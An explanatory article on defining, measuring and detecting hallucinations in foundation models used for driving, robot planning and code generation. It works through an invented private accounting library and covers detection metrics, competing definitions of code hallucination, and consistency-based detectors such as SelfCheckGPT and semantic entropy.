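# Detecting hallucinations in foundation models used for decision-making, and checking their outputs in private codebases

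## Models that make decisions and what a detector can see

Developers train a foundation model on broad data at scale and then adapt it to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Multimodal models also accept images, video or sound, and other models generate images or video. Developers can adapt a model by training it further on examples of the new task, or only by writing instructions and examples into the prompt, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. Engineers now also use these models to make decisions, such as where a car should go, what a robot arm should pick up next, or what a program should do with someone's money.

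Foundation models hallucinate. In the broad sense that suits decision-making, a hallucination is a plausible-looking output that breaks a constraint, departs from the desired behaviour or is unrelated to the task. Many researchers define the word more narrowly, often as a false statement of fact. A detector takes a model's output, and sometimes the model's internals or outside evidence, and scores how likely the output is to be a hallucination. Its capabilities depend heavily on which of these inputs it has.

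### Driving, robots and code

*Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) describes a typical driving system, in which a perception module processes the raw sensor signals, a memory bank supplies similar past situations, and a prompt generator turns both into text. The model then answers a question about what to do, and in some systems another component converts the answer into an action such as turning right or accelerating. Errors can enter at any of these points. The survey illustrates this with a search for a petrol station in which the model picks one that has closed, plots a route against the flow of traffic, and then reports pedestrians who aren't there, which leads to an improper control action. In one documented case, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had difficulty telling the state of a traffic light until the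 testers zoomed in on it.

Robot planning has the added constraint that the robot must be able to carry out the plan. SayCan, an early system in the same survey, handles this by multiplying the probability the language model gives each of the robot's skills by the estimated chance that the skill would succeed in the present surroundings. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "go to the sink", but the sponge is out of reach, so the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink. The system repeats this until the model outputs that the task is complete.

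Other robot systems have the model write a short program instead. Chakraborty and colleagues report that in one such system the generated programs called functions with nonexistent objects or locations, directed the robot to pick something up when it was already holding something, and directed it to ask for help when nobody was near.

A code-writing agent is a model that writes software, runs it, reads the result and edits its work, usually by calling tools that a developer has provided. OpenAI's commercial models can fail in the same way when they call tools. The company's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that a model "may hallucinate parameters not defined by your function schema" and advises developers to validate the arguments before calling a function.

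### An invented accounting library

Suppose a company keeps its books with a private software library. The library's function post_entry(account, amount_cents) adds an entry to an account and takes the amount in whole cents. An employee asks a coding agent for a customer refund routine and a short note on how to use it. The agent's answer contains three errors.

In one place the code calls add_entry, which doesn't exist in the library, so the program stops with an error the first time it reaches that line. In another place the code calls post_entry, which does exist, but passes dollars where the function takes cents. A customer owed a 40-dollar refund gets 40 cents, and no error message appears. The third mistake is a false claim in the note that calling post_entry again with the same arguments has no further effect, so it is safe to repeat a call after a lost connection. Every call actually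 adds another entry, so an engineer who believes the note and adds an automatic retry will sooner or later pay somebody twice.

All three look reasonable to a reader who doesn't know the library, and since the library is private, most readers (and most detectors) don't.

### What each step of generation exposes

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these intermediate numbers are the hidden states. From the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. For a prompt x and an output s made of the tokens s₁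 to sₙ, the log-probability of the whole output is a sum over the steps:

log p(s | x) = log p(s₁ | x) + log p(s₂ | x, s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

When the agent is about to name the function, the model might give "add" a probability of 0.55 and "post" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words. (These numbers are invented too.) Suppose the model samples "add" and then "_entry", which has a probability of 0.9 after "add". The wrong name as a whole then had a probability of about 0.5. The finished code shows only `add_entry`, while the token probabilities also show that "post" was a serious alternative. The hidden states contain whatever else the model computed along the way, in a form that takes further work to interpret.

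Chakraborty and colleagues classify detectors by what information they need from the model. A black-box detector uses only the text. A grey-box detector also needs the token probabilities, and a white-box detector needs the model's internal states. Black-box methods work with any model, including one available only through a chat window. White-box methods need a model whose weights the user can run, or a provider willing to run the detector for the user.

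Developers can't count on grey-box access to commercial models. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which generate a long chain of working before the answer. Another user tried four GPT-5 series models and got the probability of the chosen token from all of them, but requests for two or more candidate tokens per position failed on three. These are users' reports, not OpenAI's stated policy, and according to a later post, one of the failures no longer occurs. Still, a detector that depends on these probabilities may stop working for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

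A detector's access to the model is separate from its access to a reference, meaning whatever it compares an output with to judge that output. A black-box detector can catch add_entry by looking up the name if it has the library's source code. Without that code, even a white-box detector, which has every number the model computed, has only indirect evidence about what the library contains.

### Why models hallucinate

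In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model so that it gives high probability to the text in its training data. This rewards likely text, which is not always true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining creates errors even when the training text contains none. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. They then consider how often this classifier mislabels statements in an even mix of valid statements and random plausible errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, provided that wrong statements far outnumber valid ones and the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated to its training data.

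A model should do well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and badly where there isn't, as with birthdays. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The name post_entry is more like a birthday, because nothing in public code implies it and a private library presumably appears in no public training set even once.

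The theorem covers models straight after pretraining. Later training does reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so enough, because on most benchmarks a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It answers nearly every question, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

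A model's stored knowledge is also lossy and out of date. Training compresses an enormous dataset into a much smaller set of parameters, and developers can't retrain the model every time a fact changes. Supplying current information in the prompt helps, but not always. Chakraborty and colleagues cite work in which models didn't use relevant material in the prompt and relied on what was stored in their parameters instead. The agent could have had the library's documentation in its prompt and still written add_entry.

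Once the loop has appended a wrong token, every later token depends on it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. More than 95% of the time the first token was already "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning, and a wrong answer came with a false justification. When shown their false claims in a fresh session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

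Newer models still show this pattern. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest of a family of open models to 1.71 in a larger one, even as unsupported claims became rarer overall. It is less settled whether errors cause further errors or merely persist; *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) argues that they mostly persist. Reasoning before answering seems to matter a lot. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments on long, simple tasks in which a model's past errors caused further ones at every model size. Switching on the models' thinking mode removed the effect.

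We shouldn't put too much weight on the token-by-token format, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out, in an earlier version of their argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that people also speak one word at a time. On their account, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words.

### Detecting is not the same as fixing

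Detection produces a score or an alarm, while mitigation changes the model's output or what happens to it. Many systems do both, which makes it easy to credit one with the other's results. Agent-Driver, a driving system in Chakraborty and colleagues' survey, checks the model's proposed path for collisions with surrounding objects, which is detection. If it finds one, it has the model revise the path, which is mitigation. In a short study, its developers found no invalid outputs after revision. Because that result reflects both steps together, it doesn't show how many bad paths the collision check would miss on its own.

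Kalai and colleagues tested another such pair on four recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote two independent answers to a SimpleQA question and then judged whether they were consistent. If they weren't, the system abstained. This reduced wrong answers on all four models, but it also reduced right answers because the consistency check sometimes flagged correct ones.

### Scoring a detector

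How much such false alarms matter depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are hallucinations, and it catches 80% of the hallucinations but wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound output | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, 40 of 135, or about 30%. Precision is low even though the other two measures look respectable, because there are 19 sound outputs for every hallucination.

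F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector labels correctly, is 89.5%, but it is a poor measure because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more sound outputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

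AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but rather misleading as a forecast of how well one will perform in deployment. On a benchmark where 500 of the 1,000 outputs are hallucinations, the detector above raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. This differs from its earlier precision only because hallucinations make up a different share of the outputs.

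To make half its alarms right while still catching 80% of the hallucinations, the accounting company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 4%. But all of these measures give the same weight to a missed add_entry, which crashes on first use, as to a missed mix-up of dollars and cents, which causes wrong payments until somebody checks the books.

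## Definitions of hallucination that adapt to the task

Someone has to label each output as a hallucination or as sound before precision or recall can be calculated. This is fairly easy for a factual question, which has a correct answer to compare with, but much harder for a lane change, a robot's plan for making lunch, or a refund routine that runs without errors but pays the wrong amount.

### Why definitions made for questions don't fit plans

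Most research on hallucination has dealt with question-answering, where researchers already have the correct answers. Chakraborty and colleagues find that definitions from this work commonly describe text that reads well but is incorrect or comes from incorrect reasoning. Researchers who give the model a collection of documents also count claims that the documents don't support as hallucinations, and those who study image captions count descriptions that don't match the image.

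This kind of definition doesn't work for plans and actions. "Turn left" can be illegal, impossible, slow or dangerous, but it isn't a statement, so it can't be false. Comparing it with a reference answer doesn't help much either, because there are usually several good routes, and a plan can differ from the reference without being worse. Robotics researchers have therefore used "hallucination" for various other failures. Besides the nonexistent objects mentioned earlier, the survey's examples include wrong judgements about whether the robot can do something, incoherent reasons for an action and high confidence in an unreasonable plan.

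For code, the developers of Codex, an early model, used the term "alignment failure" for cases where a model can do a task but doesn't. They found that Codex was more likely to write buggy code when the prompt contained buggy examples. Applying this definition requires knowing how the model would have done with a better prompt, which can't be determined from a single output.

### Four measures

Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell wanted one definition that would cover all of these cases, and the broad sense of hallucination introduced earlier is theirs. To apply it, an engineer needs the output, a description of the deployment, and a way of measuring four characteristics:

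- Compliance is whether the output meets the hard constraints, which the model may never break.
- Desirability is how well the output meets the soft constraints, as scored by a cost or reward function.
- Relevancy is whether the content stays within a defined set of topics.
- Plausibility is how closely the output's syntax resembles that of normal outputs for the task, according to some critic function.

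An output is a hallucination if it looks plausible but is non-compliant, undesirable or irrelevant. The engineer can leave out any of these characteristics that don't matter for the deployment.

Question-answering is a special case of this definition. Compliance means that an answer agrees with a database of facts. Where no database exists, it can mean that several answers from the same model agree with each other. Desirability might mean that the tone is informative instead of sarcastic. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and the model also suggests a song to play while cooking, the song is irrelevant.

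Suppose the engineers of the car looking for a petrol station require every route to follow the direction of traffic, prefer short trips that end at an open station, and want the model to talk only about the route and the road. A route against the flow of traffic breaks a hard constraint. A route to a closed station breaks no hard constraint but scores badly on desirability, because the driver ends up without fuel. Unprompted remarks about other road users, which GPT-4V made in one set of driving tests, count against relevancy.

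Braking for pedestrians who aren't there is a more awkward case. The car can do it, the law permits it and it is on topic, so the only objection is that it is undesirable. The engineers could add a constraint that every object the model reports must appear in the sensor data. The survey proposes a similar constraint for image captions, that every object in the description must be in the image.

Suppose a robot must make a sandwich in as few actions as possible, using only skills it has. The model's plan has the robot slice a tomato with a knife it can't grip, return to the fridge separately for each ingredient, and wash yesterday's plates before serving. Slicing the tomato fails on compliance, the extra trips fail on desirability, and washing the plates fails on relevancy, although each step would look normal in a list of kitchen instructions.

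In the accounting library example, much depends on what the engineer writes down. All three errors are on topic and look plausible, so they differ only on the other two measures.

| Error | Compliance | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Calls add_entry, which doesn't exist | Fails if code may call only functions in the library | Fails, because the refund never goes out |
| Passes dollars instead of cents | Passes a check of names and types, fails a check of units | Fails, because the customer gets 40 cents |
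| Claims that repeating a call is safe | Passes if the constraints cover only code, fails if they cover the note | Fails if the company scores what happens when engineers follow the note |

### Narrower definitions

*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary from communication research, defines AI hallucinations as plausible outputs that contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Unlike many human falsehoods, they can arise without anyone intending to deceive. In one of Shao's examples, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

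The bee example also illustrates the difference between factuality and faithfulness. Yang and colleagues define a factuality hallucination as an output that conflicts with world knowledge or that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instructions, material in the prompt, or something the model wrote earlier. A summary can be false about the world even though it accurately repeats a satirical article, and it can happen to be true because it misreports an article that was wrong.

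Some researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but the words don't have a fixed meaning. For models that read images, Yang and colleagues call a factual error intrinsic if the model misdescribes the image, and extrinsic if it describes the image correctly but adds a claim about the world that is false or impossible to verify. Elsewhere in their survey, in a summary of another group's work, the words refer to causes, with intrinsic causes lying in the model and extrinsic ones in its knowledge.

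An output's category can depend on the prompt as well as the output. If the agent had the accounting library's documentation in its prompt, its claim about safe retries contradicts its input. Without that documentation, the claim contradicts only facts outside the prompt. A detector that compares the note with the prompt could catch the claim only in the first case.

#### Unfaithful to the facts of the world

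*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a textbook definition of a hallucination as a response that is "not faithful to the facts of the world". For code, these facts are the existing libraries, their APIs (the functions, parameters and types through which other code uses a library) and any context the user has provided. An invented function or parameter contradicts these facts, as does passing a data type that the library doesn't accept. A syntax error is not a hallucination under this definition because it only breaks the rules of the programming language. Tian and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, instead treat code errors in general as a type of hallucination.

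Miranda-Pena and colleagues measure hallucination by counting programs that produce one of four Python errors: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a wrong type. They tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old, on programming tasks that need libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of responses used library features that don't exist.

The count doesn't exactly match the definition. Python also raises a type error when a program adds a number to text, which may have nothing to do with any library. Passing dollars to post_entry misrepresents an interface the library defines, but the count would miss it because it raises no error.

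#### A probability below a threshold

Yang and colleagues offer a more general definition. Let y be the response, f the model that wrote it, and v a procedure that checks the response against the input, outside knowledge or both. The response is a hallucination if

p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε

where ε is a threshold that somebody chooses. The probability on the left comes from the checking procedure and is different from the probability the model gave its own words. In the invented example, the model gave add_entry a probability of about 0.5 when it wrote the name. A checker with the library's source code would give the same name a probability of practically zero.

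This definition usefully covers claims that nobody can confirm as well as false ones, but the label depends on the information available to the checker. Suppose the company sets ε at 0.2 and uses a judge model, a language model that assesses another model's output. Without the source code, the judge might give the claim about safe retries a probability of 0.6, since many payment systems do work that way, and the claim would pass. With the source code, it might give the claim 0.02 and label it a hallucination. Without the code, the judge could also give a true statement about an odd feature of the library 0.1, which would make that statement a hallucination under this definition.

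If the company defines hallucination by its judge's score and then uses the same judge as its detector, the evaluation is circular and the detector can never be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model used as a verifier may hallucinate too. To find out how often it does, the company needs labels from another source.

### Bug or hallucination

Most programmers would call the mix-up of dollars and cents a bug. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on whom you ask.

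*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from mistakes. A mistake is an error in syntax, logic or recall that comes from insufficient learning, an ambiguous request or random variation, such as writing `pritn("Hello")` instead of `print("Hello")`. A hallucination is fluent output that neither the input nor any underlying knowledge supports. The model often produces it with high confidence, as when it calls `calculateSquareRoot()` from a library that has no such function.

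These examples are clear enough, but the distinction depends partly on why the model made the error and how confident it was, and a reviewer can't see either in the finished code. Two models could write the same wrong line, one through a random slip and the other with great confidence.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the code and the facts. Under this test, code is a hallucination if a perfect debugger couldn't repair it without changing its grounding, meaning the real algorithms, libraries and facts that the code relies on. A quicksort routine with a wrong boundary is an ordinary error, because quicksort exists and the debugger only has to correct the boundary. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because the module doesn't exist and the debugger would have to remove the import. Code that claims to implement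 the "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring" is also a hallucination, because no such method exists.

By this test, add_entry and the claim about safe retries are hallucinations. The call that passes dollars is an error, because post_entry is the right function and the debugger only has to multiply by 100.

Gao and colleagues count misuse of a real API as a hallucination. Their example is `requests.get("url", data={"k": "v"})`. The function and its `data` parameter both exist in a popular Python library, but a programmer who wants to send a query would normally use `params`. Under the debugger test, this call is an error instead, because a debugger can fix it by changing only the parameter name.

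Dasu and colleagues recognise a grey area when the model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. They call this an error if the function could satisfy the request on some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function doesn't have. The accounting bug would therefore become a hallucination if the model added the comment "post_entry takes dollars" beside the call, even though the program would behave the same.

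The two groups also seem to differ on warnings. Gao and colleagues write that only hallucinations involve "confident yet unfounded generation". Dasu and colleagues still count a response as a hallucination if the model warns that a package may not exist but then writes code for it.

The debugger test is the more useful of the two for labelling outputs because people can apply it without access to the model. It still takes some judgement. If the agent had written `post_entyr`, most people would call it a typo, even though no function of that name exists either. It is hard to say how far a wrong name must be from a real one before correcting it changes what the code is grounded in.

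### Taxonomies of code hallucination

Gao and colleagues divide code hallucinations into three groups. Factuality hallucinations get a language or library wrong, for example by calling np.linear_regression, which NumPy doesn't have. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the request, for example by using a bubble sort where the user asked for a merge sort, or a slow algorithm where speed was essential. Compatibility hallucinations are logically correct code that fails in its environment, for example because it uses torch.compile() with a version of PyTorch older than 2.0.

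This breadth makes their distinction between mistakes and hallucinations hard to apply. They list wrong logic as a typical mistake, yet their taxonomy counts violations of logic flow as a type of hallucination. Anyone who labels data with this scheme will need an extra rule for such cases.

The taxonomy in *Refusing the Impossible* applies only to outputs that have already failed the debugger test. Dasu and colleagues give each of these outputs three labels. The first is the kind of truth it violates. Absolute hallucinations contradict things that are true everywhere and always, as when a program claims to compress every possible file. Relative hallucinations are false now but could become true. For example, the agent's code would be fine if the accounting company added a function called add_entry.

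Another label records the earliest point at which ordinary programming tools would catch the problem. A syntactic hallucination wouldn't parse. A semantic one parses but installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, as with add_entry. A factual one could compile and run even though a comment, a name or the explanation makes a false claim, as with the note about retries.

The last label describes the model's behaviour. The model may fabricate confidently, give a warning and then write the code anyway, solve a different task without saying so, or return something useless, such as a skeleton or no answer. Dasu and colleagues treat hallucinations as more severe when they are harder to detect or fix, so they rank confident factual ones near the top. This ranking makes sense for the accounting library, where the note about retries could go unnoticed for months.

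### Is the flexible definition too flexible?

Under Chakraborty and colleagues' definition, the dollars-for-cents call and the quicksort with the wrong boundary are both hallucinations, because they depart from desired behaviour and look plausible. The definition seems to cover almost any plausible-looking failure. It may also cover plans that succeed, because desirability comes from a cost or reward function and the survey sets no general threshold for it. If a robot should use as few actions as possible, an eleven-step plan deviates from the ideal when ten steps would do. The survey's measures of desirability for planning include plan length, monetary cost and model speed, so a slow answer might count too, though few people would call it a hallucination.

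The definition of relevancy is also imprecise. It covers outputs that are "completely irrelevant to the task at hand", but the song in the pasta recipe is one irrelevant remark in an otherwise useful answer. An engineer has to decide whether one such remark is enough to count the answer as a hallucination.

Plausibility is meant to exclude obvious nonsense, but the survey defines it by syntax. That excludes very little code, because any program that parses looks much like other programs. The name `add_entry` is convincing because it follows the library's naming style and describes what the programmer wants to do, neither of which is a matter of syntax.

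Dasu and colleagues better illustrate what makes readers believe an output. They told models to use dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, several configuration options and a security tip. For another nonexistent package, MiniMax-M3 named Microsoft as the source, which gives readers much less reason to check. These details are persuasive for reasons unrelated to syntax. Plausibility also depends on the reader, because a maintainer of the accounting library would spot add_entry immediately and a new employee wouldn't.

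The survey is ambiguous about how much plausibility matters. Chakraborty and colleagues include it in their formal definition, but when advising engineers they treat it as optional, to be included if the people affected care about being deceived. Without that requirement, "hallucination" means any failure to meet the specification.

A more practical objection is that the engineer chooses the constraints. The accounting company could leave units out of its specification, check only names and types, and report that its agent never breaks a constraint when it calls post_entry. Even an honest engineer will miss some constraints. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend starting with the hard constraints of the setting, then asking the people affected by the model's decisions what they want, and then trying varied inputs and reading the developer's own account of the model's failures. They accept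 that this won't uncover every failure. If nobody at the company thinks about retries, the false claim in the note breaks no rule, so it counts as sound even though customers still get paid twice.

No one can test a detector without first choosing what to count as a hallucination. Miranda-Pena and colleagues began with the facts of the world but ended up counting four types of Python error. Yang and colleagues' definition needs a checker and a threshold. For a car or a robot, someone has to list the unacceptable actions before anyone can measure how often the model proposes one. Formal constraint checkers, which test a plan against exact rules, also need that list before they can run. With the flexible definition, other people can at least read and criticise these choices.

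This is a good argument for writing a specification, but it doesn't show that every breach of one should be called a hallucination. A bug in a real algorithm and a call to an invented function need different remedies. Tests may find the bug, while a search of the library will find the invented function. The four measures work better as a checklist for deciding what to detect than as an account of what hallucinations have in common. A company that uses them should report each kind of failure separately, along with the constraints it chose.

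### How the definition changes the rate

Dasu and colleagues' experiment shows how much a reported hallucination rate can vary. They wrote 270 programming requests, all but a few of which nobody can satisfy because they name something that doesn't exist or demand something impossible. The exceptions include requests with a misspelled package name that the model could simply correct. They also wrote 91 similar requests that have a solution. They used impossible requests because a failed test on an ordinary task could mean either a bug or a fabrication. They then tested 17 models with public weights, released between 2023 and 2026, and had Claude Opus 4.6 label the responses. On a sample of 138, its labels agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

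The models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests, refused 31%, and gave sound answers to the remaining 15%. The 54% includes every kind of ungrounded response, but readers can use the paper's breakdown to estimate the rate under narrower definitions.

| What counts as a hallucination | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Any ungrounded response | 54% |
| The same, but leaving out responses that warn the user first | 44% |
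| Only confident fabrication without a warning | 36% |
| Only code that installs, imports or calls something nonexistent | 25% |

The two middle figures are the least certain, because the judge and the human labeller agreed on the model's behaviour only 67% of the time. The last row is more certain. Much of the gap between 25% and 54% is code that could run but comes with a false claim about what it does.

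The measured hallucination rate also depends on how empty answers are counted. MiniMax-M3 sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and never answered, and Dasu and colleagues counted these cases as hallucinations. This added about five points to its rate of 23%, which was still the lowest of the 17. Under the flexible definition, an empty answer presumably isn't a hallucination, because it doesn't look like a plausible answer.

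The choice of requests can affect the hallucination rate more than any of this. CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, hallucinated on 90% of the impossible requests and 16% of the solvable ones. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, which Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite, found that the same model invented packages 26% of the time. These figures don't contradict each other, but reporting only one of them would be misleading.

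The rate can also change with the unit counted. Gao and colleagues describe one measure of the average number of invented elements per API call and another of the share of calls with at least one. Suppose a program makes ten calls, and two of them have both a wrong name and wrong parameters. The average is 0.4 and the share is 20%. If the company counts whole programs instead, the rate is 100%.

Suppose the accounting company reviews 200 of its agent's answers. Six call a function that doesn't exist, ten misuse a real function without causing an error message, eight make a false claim about the library, and 30 are correct but longer than the company's style guide allows. The other 146 are fine, and no answer has more than one problem. The company's detector looks up each function name an answer uses in the library, so it catches only the six answers with invented functions.

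| Rule for counting | Hallucinations | Rate | Detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four Python errors of Miranda-Pena and colleagues | 6 | 3% | 100% |
| The debugger test of Dasu and colleagues | 14 | 7% | 43% |
| The broader taxonomy of Gao and colleagues | 24 | 12% | 25% |
| The four measures of Chakraborty and colleagues, with length as a soft constraint | 54 | 27% | 11% |

The agent and the detector are the same in every row. A supplier could truthfully advertise that this detector catches every hallucination, even though it misses all 10 answers that misuse a real function, including any that pay customers in cents instead of dollars.

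## Comparing repeated answers from the same model

Looking up function names requires having the library. An engineer with no reference can still ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA compared two answers, but most detectors of this kind use five to twenty.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why comparing repeated answers might work. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, so repeated draws mostly agree. After "John Smith is a", the model has little information about what should follow, so each draw may name a different profession. Disagreement is therefore a sign of guessing. The method is black-box because it needs only the model's text. The draws must be random, because software that always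 takes the most probable token will produce much the same answer every time, whether or not the model is guessing.

### Checking each sentence against other samples

SelfCheckGPT, the detector that Manakul and colleagues built on this idea, starts with the answer the user would see and draws N further answers to the same prompt (20 in the main experiments). It then checks every sentence of the first answer against every one of the others. In the most accurate version, a judge model reads one sampled answer and says whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence i is the average of these marks:

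S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

If 15 of the 20 samples fail to support a birth date, the sentence containing it scores 0.75.

The other four versions replace the judge with a method that takes less compute or is more specialised. One uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier trained to predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Another measures how similar the sentences are. A third generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The simplest counts words and gives a sentence a bad score if it contains a word that rarely appears in the samples.

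No suitable test set existed, so Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% had minor inaccuracies, and 40% had nothing to do with the real subject.

Each detector's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all levels of recall. A random detector would score 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences were hallucinated. The judge version scored 93.4 and the NLI version 92.5, while the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Counting words scored 85.6, which is surprisingly good for such a crude method.

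All of these scores look better than they are because chance alone gives 73. On the reverse task of picking out the accurate sentences, where chance is 27, the judge version scored 67.1. Models today get far more than 27% of such sentences right, so hallucinations are rarer and a larger share of the alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs.

The judge version also requires many model calls. An average article has eight sentences, so checking it against 20 samples takes 160 calls to the judge. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few samples. With ChatGPT as the judge, the correlation between the detector's article scores and the human scores was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four.

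### Looking for contradictions

A sample may fail to support a sentence because it covers something else. If one biography mentions the subject's schooling and another doesn't, SelfCheckGPT's judge answers "no" even when the sentence is true. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by making the model write about the same fact twice. If the two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false, so detecting the error doesn't require a reference.

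In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. An extraction tool reduces this to a subject, a relation and an object. The detector then gives ChatGPT the preceding text again, along with "He; was born;" and a blank, and asks for a sentence that fills the gap. This time ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960. A second model, the analyser, explains whether the two sentences can both be true, then answers yes or no.

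Mündler and colleagues found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in encyclopaedia-style descriptions, and their detector reached an F1 of about 80%. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, so picking the better one would often leave an error in place. Their mitigation step deletes the disputed detail instead. In one example, it left only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States. They couldn't settle 35.2% of the contradictions from online text, which suggests the method might help where a search wouldn't, such as for a private code library.

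A real contradiction between two sentences proves that the model made an error, but two matching sentences can both be false. This reasoning applies only to claims, not to actions. "Turn left" and "turn right" are different actions, but they don't contradict each other, and both may lead to the petrol station.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) study a narrower problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

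Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes. Computing it directly over the wording of the answers would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as two outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sample ten answers and first sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a language model or an NLI model makes that decision. The probability of a group Cᵢ is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled answers in it, adjusted for their length and rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. For a question x, the semantic entropy is then

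SE(x) = − Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can serve as an estimate of P(Cᵢ | x). This discrete, black-box version performed about as well in tests as the version that uses token probabilities.

Suppose the accounting company asks its agent ten times whether it is safe to repeat a call to post_entry after a lost connection. Seven answers claim that it is safe, two warn that it would create a second entry, and one claims that the library would reject the repeat. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

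SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. If the model answers all ten times that repeating the call is safe, the only share is 1 and the entropy is zero, even though every answer is wrong.

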